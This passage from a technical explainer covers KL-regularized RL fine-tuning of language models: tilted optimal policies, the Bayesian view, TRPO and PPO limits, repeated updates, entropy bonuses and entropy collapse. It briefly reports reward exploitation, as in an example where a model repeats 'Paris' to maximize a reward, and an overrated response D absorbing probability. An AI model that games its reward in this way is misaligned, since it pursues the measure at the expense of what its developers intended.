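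For the summaries, β was 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. In the human-judged style experiments, β was adjusted during training to reach a chosen divergence. With rewards scaled to a variance of 1, β = 0.1 is a weak penalty in the sense that, if one response's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the pretrained policy's ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000.

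### Trained policies against the computed optimum

Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO came to the optimum by using a reward they knew exactly. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. A 124-million-parameter model then learned to continue book excerpts in a positive tone.

Sampling many continuations from ρ and averaging their rewards, with each weighted by exp(r/β), gives an estimate of the tilted policy's reward. Repeating this for different values of β gives a curve of reward against KL divergence. No policy can lie above the curve, because a policy with more reward at the same divergence would have a higher objective value than the optimum.

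After two million episodes, the number used in the main experiments, PPO's policies were well below the curve. More training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall came mostly from incomplete optimization rather than the penalty. The policies in the main experiments had probably not reached their targets either. When training stops early, the resulting policy depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

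The comparison covers only moderate divergences, because the weighting method fails when the best responses are rare under the prior. In the four-response example, 100 samples from the pretrained policy have a 90% chance of not including D, although D has a probability of 0.905 under the optimal policy when β is 0.25.

More training doesn't help if the model cannot represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. At β = 0.2, the exact tilted policy would be correct about 99% of the time and spread its probability over all nine correct sequences. The trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the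 previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman also saw collapse with weak penalties in a model that could represent the target, because gradient ascent moved quickly toward correct answers early in training.

### Korbak, Perez and Buckley's Bayesian argument

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the tilted policy to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

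Korbak and colleagues begin with plain reward maximization. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces that text every time. They call this distribution collapse, and they do not attribute it to poor exploration or a faulty reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they would not want a model that writes only the best text. The blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model learned to repeat the word as often as it could, even though one mention was enough for the reward.

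Second, they argue that the KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian updating. Bayes' theorem multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalizes. The tilted policy does the same, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For exp(r/β) to be a probability, no reward can be above zero, but subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the tilted policy is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

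We can also do this updating without training. In the four-response example, subtracting 3 from each reward gives likelihoods of 0.050 for A, 0.135 for B and C, and 1 for D. If we sample from the pretrained policy and keep each response with probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about 7.6% of the samples, and these follow the tilted policy exactly.

Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference, which looks for the policy closest to the target within some family. Another method is to discard some samples. A third, generative distributional control, trains a model toward the target by minimizing the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which is not equivalent to maximizing a reward. Korbak and colleagues report that this third method performs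 about as well as RL with a KL penalty.

The paper argues that divergence minimization explains the success of RLHF, because RL leads to degenerate text without it, while divergence minimization works well even without RL. On this view, calling the method RL merely redescribes it.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, applied this separation to agents built on models whose weights they could not change. Their method runs several attempts at a task in parallel and uses a small trained model to predict how each will turn out. It then drops weak attempts and copies promising ones, so the surviving attempts approximate the tilted policy. The method beat prompting methods in three test environments, and with enough computation it also beat models trained with GRPO.

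### How well the argument holds up

The two objectives are algebraically equivalent, and nobody in this debate disputes that. The claims about collapse are more open to question. In the Paris example, all texts that mention Paris earn the same reward, so a policy that writes varied sentences about the city would be as optimal as one that repeats its name. The collapse must therefore come from the training process. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation by proving, for a simplified problem, that without a KL penalty, GRPO and the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE eventually converge to a single option, even when several are good.

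Collapse in the limit need not ruin a real training run, though. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained models of three and four billion parameters on mathematics, with a reward for correct answers. Training without any KL penalty was stable, and lowering β generally improved accuracy. One model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 58.3% to 66.9% and was highest at the end of training. When they instead rewarded that model for text to which its original version assigned high probability, accuracy peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, largely because shorter answers have higher probability. So whether plain reward maximization degenerates within a practical run depends a great deal on the reward, and a checker for mathematical answers leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

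The penalty does not reliably keep a model's outputs varied. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute much of the lost variety to the target distribution, because a small β concentrates it and responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the prior. They add reward to good responses that are rare under the prior. In the four-response example, an extra reward of 1.63β for C would make it as likely as B.

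*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to the order of the two distributions in KL(π||π*), which favors policies that concentrate on part of the target. This can explain results like Dymetman's three-token model, where the policy cannot match the target. It cannot explain a loss of variety in a policy that does match the target, because the divergence is then zero in either order.

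Another fix is to change what the penalty measures. An ordinary KL penalty also penalizes a model for moving probability from wrong answers to right ones. For example, a model that starts at 10% correct incurs a penalty of at least 2.3β if it becomes correct every time. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalizing only changes in the distribution among correct answers. With a binary reward and any positive β, the optimal policy is then always correct and keeps the correct answers in their original relative proportions. The ordinary penalty only approaches this optimum as β goes to zero. In tests on several mathematics datasets, the new penalty outperformed an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

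Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues had found. The tilted policy offers a partial explanation. If rewards under the prior follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy raises average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2KL). But this relation compares the optima for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues' finding describes how reward and divergence change as training moves toward a single optimum.

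The second, which seems more serious, is that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares every likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and Bayes' theorem gives no reason to prefer counting it once or twice. Yet in the four-response example, the overrated answer D has a probability of 1% or 91% depending on β.

Commenters on the blog post questioned whether a random policy is desirable. One argued that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and that anyone who wants ten different answers should include variety in the reward. Another noted that a model which searches the web or talks with people has to act on what it observes, so one wants a good policy there. Korbak replied that the answer depends on whether the model is supposed to be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts, and granted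 that collapse to the best action may be right for a decision-maker.

In the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) gives a more practical argument for staying near the prior, because nobody can be sure the reward is right and human text contains a great deal of information about what people want. Korbak also distinguishes the claim that RLHF amounts to Bayesian conditioning in the limit from the stronger claim that policies trained in practice behave like conditioned models. The first claim does not establish the second because training can stop short of the optimum, and Ziegler and colleagues' policies had still not reached the computed optimum after two million episodes.

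Another commenter expected the choice of method to matter little as long as training changes the policy only slightly. In that case, the commenter wrote, a well-tuned PPO does not need the KL penalty, because PPO already controls how fast the policy changes.

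## A KL limit to the previous policy changes the path

PPO limits movement away from the previous policy, which changes after every update. A policy can therefore stay within the limit at every update and still end up far from the pretrained model. With exact updates and a fixed reward, it ends up producing only the highest-reward responses, the same result as maximizing reward without any regularizer.

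### Why large updates fail

The optimizer has to evaluate a new policy using samples from the old one. Suppose a response has two sentences, and the policy independently includes a joke in each with probability p. The reward is 1 for no jokes, 2 for one joke, and −5 for two. At p = 0.1, the average reward is 1.12.

In samples from this policy, a joke usually improves the response, because the other sentence usually has none. Extrapolating linearly from these samples gives an average reward of 1.12 + 0.4(p − 0.1), which reaches 1.48 at p = 1, when every sentence contains a joke. But a policy that jokes in every sentence always gets −5. The true average is 1 + 2p − 8p², which peaks at p = 0.125 and falls to zero at p = 0.5.

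*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of estimate a surrogate objective. It uses the old policy's advantages and its frequency of reaching each situation, and changes only the action probabilities. The surrogate and the true average have the same value and slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The slope doesn't show how small the step has to be.

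If the whole response counts as one action with a fixed reward, as in the four-response example, this error disappears. Sampling error remains, because a small batch will usually miss a rare response such as D. The optimizer also multiplies each sample's advantage by the ratio w, so if the policy moves far, the estimate can depend mostly on a few responses with very large ratios.

Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, trained language models on mathematics problems and refreshed the policy that generated the samples only once every 64 updates, so most updates used samples from an older version of the policy. With no limit on policy change, models of 8 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then lost much of their accuracy. Runs with PPO's clip improved more slowly but did not collapse.

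### TRPO's constrained step

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) starts from a bound on the surrogate's error:

η(π) ≥ L(π) − C max KL(π_old||π)

Here η is the true expected reward, L is the surrogate, and the maximum runs over all situations (for a language model, all partial texts). The constant C is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value of the advantage and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

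The proof runs the two policies side by side so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they disagree, so its errors come from cases with two or more disagreements. In the joke example, these are the responses with two jokes. If the policies disagree with probability α at each step, the probability of such cases is of order α², and the KL divergence is always at least α². *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds with the two policies in either order.

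At the old policy, the right-hand side of the bound equals the current expected reward. A new policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't do worse than the old one. Unfortunately, with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a penalty that strong allows only tiny steps. TRPO uses a constraint instead:

maximize E[wA] subject to E[KL(π_old||π)] ≤ δ

The experiments used a δ of 0.01. The algorithm approximates the objective as linear and the divergence as quadratic, computes the best step, and runs a line search along it.

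The practical algorithm lacks the full guarantee because it limits the average divergence instead of the maximum, and because the theory does not account for errors in the estimated advantages. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a weaker guarantee, a worst-case limit that depends on δ on how much a step can reduce performance.

The constraint made a practical difference. The natural policy gradient differs from one version of TRPO only in using a fixed penalty coefficient. On simulated robots, TRPO learned every task, while the natural policy gradient did well on the two easier ones but never learned to hop or walk forward, even though the researchers had searched for its best step size.

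### PPO's penalty and PPO's clip

PPO replaces TRPO's calculation with ordinary gradient ascent, repeated over the same batch. The PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues offers two ways to limit the change. The first is a penalty, with coefficient c:

maximize E[wA − c KL(π_old||π)]

After each update, the software measures the divergence. It halves c if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles c if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted their β to reach a target, but they measured divergence from the pretrained model, so their target applied to the policy's total movement since the start of training.

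The second way is the clip described earlier:

maximize E[min(wA, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)]

The minimum makes the clip one-sided. If a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, the clip does not remove the gradient, so the optimizer can make the token more probable again.

Schulman and colleagues compared these options on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot scored much worse than random. The best fixed penalty scored 0.72, the best adaptive penalty 0.74, and the clip at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. These runs had no fixed prior or entropy bonus, so the improvement over −0.39 came entirely from limiting how far the policy moved from the previous one.

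### The first gradient step ignores both terms

Every update begins with the new policy equal to the old one. KL(π_old||π) is then zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero whatever the coefficient. Every ratio w is 1, well inside the clip's range. Neither the KL penalty nor the clip therefore affects the first gradient step. They start to matter at the second step, once the policy has moved.

Some training code takes only one gradient step on each batch before collecting new samples. Each step then starts from the policy that collected the samples, so neither the penalty nor the clip has any effect. Bai and colleagues turned the clip off when they ran a comparison of this kind. A fixed-prior penalty still has an effect, because its gradient is zero at the start of training but generally not after the policy has moved away from the pretrained model.

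TRPO also takes one step per batch, but its KL limit still affects that step. TRPO uses the curvature of the divergence, which isn't zero at the old policy, to set the step's direction and length. PPO's clip can also affect the first step if the probability ratios don't all start at 1. This happens when the samples come from an older policy, or when the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities.

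### Repeated updates multiply

Now suppose that the optimizer solves each penalized problem exactly. Take one prompt with fixed rewards, and put the new policy first in the divergence, as in the common template:

maximize Σ π(y) A(y) − c KL(π||π_old)

This is the fixed-prior problem with π_old in place of the pretrained model, so the earlier derivation gives the solution:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) exp(A(y)/c) / Z

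The advantage here is the reward minus a baseline that is the same for every response. The baseline cancels when Z rescales the probabilities, so exp(r(y)/c) gives the same policy. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the sixteen-response recipe, would change the effective c from one update to the next.)

The next update starts from π_new and multiplies by the same exponential again. After k updates,

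π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(k r(y)/c)

where π_0 is the pretrained policy. In the four-response example with c = 1, this gives:

| Updates | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from previous policy | KL from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.302 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.443 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.570 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.558 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 1.032 | 0.262 | 0.867 |
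| 3 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.066 | 0.547 | 2.047 | 0.550 | 3.446 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.015 | 0.905 | 2.807 | 0.310 | 6.035 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.986 | 2.973 | 0.058 | 6.757 |

The first update gives exactly the fixed-prior optimum for β = 1. A run with a fixed prior would stay there, with D at 1.3%. Here the software replaces the reference with the latest policy after each update, and D rises to 12%, 55%, 91% and 99% over the next four updates, although the formula and coefficient haven't changed.

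Bai and colleagues show that when rewards are binary, each exact update adds 1/c to the log-odds of a correct response (they write β for c). The log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of being correct. A model that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and must reach +4.6 to be correct 99% of the time. That takes ten updates at c = 1 and 92 at c = 10. A larger coefficient slows the policy down, but the probability of success still tends to one. They write that using the previous policy as the reference "controls updates while allowing cumulative movement" away from the initial model.

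### Convergence to the unregularized optimum

For a single choice with fixed rewards, the average reward can't fall. Keeping the old policy gives zero divergence, so the new policy's average reward minus c times its divergence must be at least the old policy's average reward. For example, the third update in the table has a divergence of 0.550 and raises the average reward by 1.015.

Rawlik and colleagues used the same argument for sequences of decisions. Their 2010 progress report proves that expected costs never rise from one round to the next. Costs that never rise and can't go below zero must converge, but possibly to a value above the minimum. In the report, they only conjectured that the policy becomes optimal, and the proof mentioned earlier came in their 2012 paper. They also conjectured that the final policy would choose uniformly among the best actions that the initial policy might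 take. For a single choice, this fails unless those actions start out equally likely, because two actions with the same cost get the same multiplier in every round.

The TRPO paper by Schulman and colleagues left a similar gap. It guarantees that the policy never gets worse, but the policy could still stop improving before it is optimal. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) closed the gap for an exact version of TRPO. It showed that each update multiplies the old policy by exp(ηA) in every situation, where A is the old policy's advantage and η is a learning rate, equal to 1/c in the notation used here. This makes exact TRPO identical to MDP-E, an older algorithm for problems in which the rewards may change over time. Earlier work had shown that MDP-E's average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy, so exact TRPO converges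 to the optimal policy when the rewards don't change.

Neu and colleagues study the penalty form and note that TRPO's constraint changes only the learning rate. They also put the new policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in the TRPO paper, but this matters little for small steps. The proof makes a bigger assumption, that the advantages are correct and every action in every situation has its own freely adjustable probability. Neither is true of a neural network trained on samples. In their grid experiment, which involved estimating how the environment worked, very large learning rates made the methods converge to a smaller reward.

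### More than a limit on step size

For exact updates, the previous-policy term mainly limits the size of each step, but this description leaves out several things.

B and C, which have equal rewards, keep their original ratio in every row of the table, as they do under a fixed-prior penalty. If someone corrected D's reward to 0, repeated updates would converge to the same mixture of B and C that the fixed-prior optimum approaches as β goes to zero. The pretrained model therefore permanently affects how the policy divides probability among equally good responses. Training on samples may not preserve these proportions, though. In the simplified problem mentioned earlier, GRPO eventually collapsed.

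Real training also stops after a finite number of updates. By the formula for π_k, k exact updates with coefficient c give the fixed-prior optimum for β = c/k. The second row of updates in the table matches the optimum for β = 0.5, and the fourth matches β = 0.25. Over the roughly 2,000 updates of Ziegler and colleagues' style runs, exact updates with c = 200 would end near the fixed-prior optimum for β = 0.1. Further training would move the policy beyond that point, though someone who saw only the final policy could think the previous-policy term had held it there.

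The size of each step is also a poor guide to the total distance. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples it. Suppose that each of 50 updates has a divergence of 0.0001 from the policy before it, which adds up to 0.005. If all the updates push in the same direction, the total change is 50 times the first one, and the final policy's divergence from the starting policy is about 2,500 × 0.0001, or 0.25. If the directions are unrelated, it is about 0.005. The larger steps in the table show the same effect, since their divergences add up to 1.32 but the final policy has a divergence of 6.76 from the pretrained model.

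Limiting KL divergence from the previous policy can also change the final policy when different prompts share parameters. Bai and colleagues construct a model with two prompts and two parameters. It initially answers the first prompt correctly half the time and the second at most one time in 64. The two prompts' gradients point in partly opposite directions, and the first prompt's is much larger because the gradient is small when success is rare. Ordinary gradient ascent on the reward drives the second prompt's success rate to zero, so the average reward never exceeds 0.5. Exact KL-penalized updates with penalty coefficient c raise the log-odds of success on both prompts by 1/c each time, and both success rates approach 100%. If c = 1 and the second prompt's success rate starts at one in 64, the rates are 99% and 70% after five updates.

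Smaller steps would not have helped gradient ascent, because the proof already assumes infinitely small steps. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how much the parameters change, whereas the KL penalty measures it by how much the probabilities change, and the two measures lead to different directions.

### Clipping does not enforce a KL limit

PPO's clip doesn't keep the KL divergence from the previous policy below any fixed value, though it is often called a trust region. The clip applies only to the tokens in the batch. It removes the incentive to push their probability ratios outside the clipping range, but the ratios can still move outside it.

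*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) demonstrates the first problem with bell-curve policies, which a robot might use to choose a force. A new curve can be much narrower than the old one and still give the sampled action the same density. The action's ratio is then 1, while the divergence between the curves can be arbitrarily large. The same thing can happen with the four responses. Suppose a batch contains only A and B, and an update leaves both unchanged but lowers C from 0.049 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to D. Both ratios in the batch are 1, so the clip has no effect, yet KL(π_old||π) is 0.30, thirty times TRPO's limit. Nothing in this batch rewards such a change, but it can happen as a side effect because a neural network's parameters affect many responses at once.

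Even the sampled ratios can leave the clip's range. Once a ratio has passed the limit in the favored direction, its token contributes no gradient, so the clipped objective doesn't pull it back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a step can go arbitrarily far past the boundary, whereas the KL-penalty version of PPO implicitly defines a trust region. For language models, the clip also applies to each token separately. If every token in a 100-token response became 1.2 times as likely, each would be within the usual limit, but the whole response would be about 83 million times as likely as before.

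*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) partly defends bounded ratios. TRPO's guarantee depends on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the ratios of all actions stay between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation can't exceed 0.1. Bounding every ratio would therefore create a kind of trust region, but PPO's clip doesn't keep all of them within that range.

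Policies trained with PPO often stay close to their predecessors, and a small learning rate may be much of the reason. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that with the clip removed and a small learning rate, the average divergence between successive policies stayed small on all eight simulated robot tasks.

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, tested a smoother alternative to the clip on a language model with one billion parameters. Like the clip, it stops pushing a token once its probability has changed enough in the favored direction. The policy moved much farther from the one that generated the samples when advantages were computed from pairs of responses to the same prompt than when they came from a learned value function. Replacing the clip did not consistently reduce this movement. Rane and colleagues attribute such drift to shared parameters,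 other terms in the loss, later steps on different samples and advantages that change sign.

### Averaging out estimation errors

A KL penalty to the previous policy has another benefit besides keeping the surrogate accurate. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, show that it makes the policy depend on an average of past value estimates. The repeated update explains why. If q_1, q_2 and so on are the successive estimates of an action's value, then

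π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp((q_1(a) + … + q_k(a))/c)

The sum is k times the average estimate, so independent errors partly cancel. With a fixed prior, the exact solution in each round would use only the latest estimate.

Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1, but each estimate of the gap has random error with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm that uses only the latest estimate picks the worse action 46% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the sum of the estimated gaps is 100 on average with a standard deviation of about 32, so the sum has the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time.

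Vieillard and colleagues use this to bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. In their bound, errors average out instead of accumulating, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the time horizon rather than its square. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, the method converges when errors are independent and average to zero, whereas standard approximate dynamic programming may not converge under those conditions.

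Errors that are always in the same direction don't cancel. In the four-response example, D's inflated reward counts again at every update. An early error also stays in the sum until later estimates outweigh it, which is the fault Fox and colleagues found in Ψ-learning. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) makes a related objection to a constant coefficient, which gives every round equal weight even though errors tend to be largest early in training. The paper proposes a stronger penalty whenever errors are large.

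Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, and support the theory with experiments. *StaQ* (2025) gives a specific reason for doubt, which is that successive errors are correlated because training usually starts each new value estimate from the previous network and reuses much of the same data. But *StaQ* also reports that, in simple environments, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error as training went on.

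## An entropy bonus pulls toward uniform randomness

Like a KL penalty to a fixed prior, an entropy bonus has a reference that never changes, so it shifts the policy that training converges to. But its reference is the uniform distribution, so the optimal policy depends only on the rewards and the size of the bonus, and not on the pretrained model's knowledge of language.

### The optimum under a constant bonus

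With N possible responses, entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from uniform, as shown earlier. A bonus of α times the entropy is therefore a penalty of α times that divergence, plus a constant. The derivation of the tilted policy applies again, with 1/N in place of the pretrained probabilities. Since 1/N is the same for every response, it cancels in the rescaling and leaves

π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α)

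Here is the four-response example with α = 1, next to the earlier fixed-prior optimum:

| Response | Pretrained probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Optimum with entropy bonus, α = 1 | Optimum with fixed prior, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.457 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.102 | 0.443 |
| C | 0.049 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.102 | 0.087 |
| D | 0.001 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.757 | 0.013 |

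The overrated response D is about 58 times as likely as under the fixed-prior penalty, because its low pretrained probability no longer counts against it. B and C have the same reward, so they become equally likely, although the pretrained model produces B five times as often as C.

A stronger bonus doesn't solve the problem. Raising α lowers D's probability only toward 0.25, and because D has the highest reward, its probability stays above 0.25 at every α. Raising β brings it back toward 0.001. If D's reward were corrected to 0, D would still have a probability of 0.134 at α = 1, the same as A, because their rewards would be equal and nothing else in the formula differs between them. With the fixed prior at β = 1, D's probability would be less than 0.001.

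### How much entropy text can have

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 50,257, or 10.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A policy reaches this maximum only by choosing every token with equal probability, which produces gibberish.

Less extreme policies can also gain entropy from gibberish. If a policy always picks one sensible next token, splitting the probability evenly with a second sensible token would add 0.69 nats of entropy. Spreading 1% of the probability over the other 50,256 tokens instead would add 0.16 nats and put at least one random token into 63% of 100-token responses.

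The bonus also adds up over the tokens, whereas a response often earns a single reward at the end. Suppose a correct response of 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 1. At α = 0.001, uniform gibberish of the same length would collect a total bonus of 10.8, over ten times as much. (Averaging both the reward term and the bonus over tokens, as many programs do, leaves this comparison unchanged.)

Training may never get near that optimum. The model computes each token's probability from a score, and the entropy gradient on that score is roughly proportional to the probability. A pretrained model gives nonsense tokens tiny probabilities, so the bonus barely changes their scores at first, but its effect grows once they gain some probability.

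### How far a KL penalty is an entropy bonus

The earlier identity for Sequence Tutor's Q variant, rearranged, splits the fixed-prior penalty into two parts:

−KL(π||π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref]

A fixed-prior penalty with coefficient β therefore contains an entropy bonus with the same coefficient, plus a reward of β times the log-probability that the frozen model gives to the response.

Ziegler and colleagues were referring to the first part when they wrote that the KL term "plays the role of an entropy bonus". The second part matters just as much:

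| Policy | Entropy | Average log-probability under the pretrained model | Sum, equal to −KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.751 | −0.751 | 0 |
| Fixed-prior optimum, β = 1 | 0.988 | −1.130 | −0.142 |
| Uniform | 1.386 | −2.917 | −1.530 |

Moving from the pretrained policy to the uniform one raises entropy by 0.635 nats but lowers average log-probability by 2.166. The optimum at β = 1 is more random than the pretrained policy, so strengthening the KL penalty from there makes it less random. Strengthening an entropy bonus, by contrast, always makes its optimum more random. Both regularizers increase randomness when the reward has concentrated the policy. At β = 0.25, where D dominates, the entropy is only 0.370, and a somewhat stronger KL penalty raises it.

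So the statement fairly describes how the penalty resists collapse, but it is wrong about what the penalty pulls toward. Ziegler and colleagues' penalty pulled toward a prior that was less random than the original model, because they had lowered its temperature.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) repeat the claim and add that the term keeps the policy from settling too early on a single mode. They trained a seven-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model and compared several ways of restraining PPO. Only an entropy bonus or a KL penalty kept training stable for long. Either term can therefore prevent a collapse, even though their optima differ. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) repeats a related argument that a KL penalty preserves entropy by keeping the policy near a stable reference. How much entropy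 it preserves depends on how random the reference is.

### Entropy in the loss and entropy in the return

When a response has many tokens, there are two ways to reward entropy, and they can lead to different policies.

A program can include each step's entropy in the loss as a bonus. The optimizer then makes the choice of the next token slightly more random at every partial text in the batch. It treats the partial texts as fixed, so an early token gets no credit for leading to a point with many good continuations. A3C, a 2016 algorithm by Mnih and colleagues, uses this form of bonus, following an idea Williams and Peng introduced in 1991.

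The alternative is to include entropy in the return, the total reward from a step onward. Each step's reward becomes r − α log π(a|s), and the policy maximizes the sum. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (2018), work this way. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives the gradient, which credits each token for the randomness of its own choice and of all later choices.

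Suppose a response starts with X or Y, with one possible ending after X and four after Y. All five responses earn the same reward. With entropy in the return, each response has probability 0.2, so the policy picks Y 80% of the time. With the bonus in the loss, the policy picks X and Y equally often, so each response starting with Y has probability 0.125. Only the return version gives whole responses probabilities proportional to exp(reward/α). The return version also favors longer responses, because every extra token can add entropy. If the whole response counts as one action, the two versions are the same.

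Neu and colleagues doubt that A3C converges. Each iteration works toward a policy proportional to

exp(A_k(s,a)/α)

where A_k is the advantage under the current policy, measured without the entropy bonus. TRPO's update contains a similar exponential but multiplies it by the old policy. In A3C, the old policy affects the result only through the advantages and the states it visits. Both change after every iteration, and so does the objective, so gradient ascent may never settle. They add that the objective is not convex, which means that it could also settle at a bad local optimum.

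This problem does not arise with one prompt and fixed rewards. The advantages then differ from the rewards only by a constant, so the first exact update with α = 1 gives D a probability of 0.757 and later updates don't change it. Repeated previous-policy updates would instead push that probability toward 1. Convergence is doubtful only when the value of an early action depends on how the policy will act later.

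### Constant and shrinking bonuses

A constant bonus keeps the policy from ever reaching the reward maximum, but a bonus that shrinks to zero can encourage exploration early without this lasting effect. If α is 1/k at the k-th update, the exact optimum in the four-response example gives D a probability of 0.757 at the first update, 0.962 at the second and 0.999 at the fourth. Repeated previous-policy updates with c = 1 would give the same numbers if they started from a uniform policy.

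Neu and colleagues compared constant and shrinking regularization on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200. The largest reward was farthest from the start. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9, and hitting a wall carried a penalty of 0.1. The agent had to learn how the grid worked during training, which lasted 500 rounds of 500 samples each. The researchers ran every method 20 times at each of many regularization strengths.

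The method with a uniform reference and a constant coefficient didn't find the optimal policy at any strength. The others sometimes did at intermediate strengths. Two of these used an entropy bonus that shrank in proportion to 1/k, and they did slightly better overall than the methods with a moving reference. One of the two optimized the A3C-style objective, and the other optimized a version with a convergence guarantee. Their results were very similar, so the theoretical objection made little difference on this grid.

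Neu and colleagues conclude that fixing both the coefficient and the reference is a bad choice. The conclusion is reasonable for a task like theirs, where the reward is correct and the uniform reference contains no information about the route. RLHF usually fixes both on purpose, with an informative reference and a reward that may be wrong.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Most recent work on entropy in language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Entropy tends to collapse early in this training, making the policy nearly deterministic.

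*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, measured the fall in entropy during training on eleven models from four families, with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain. Performance R and entropy H fit the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, which limits performance to b − a when entropy reaches zero.

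*Recipe* (2025), the researchers' summary published with the training library verl, explains why entropy falls. Making an already likely token more likely lowers entropy, while making a rare token more likely raises it. In their runs, tokens with high advantages tended to be likely already. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that models whose entropy collapses more also have less reliable confidence.

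PPO's clip can also change entropy, even in a run with no entropy bonus. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the clip's lower limit raises entropy and its upper limit reduces it.

Shen proves that for a simplified policy the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy, so learning nearly stops when the entropy is close to zero, however good or bad the policy is. In GRPO, for example, if all sixteen responses to a prompt are identical, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that sampling at a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

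### When a plain bonus fails

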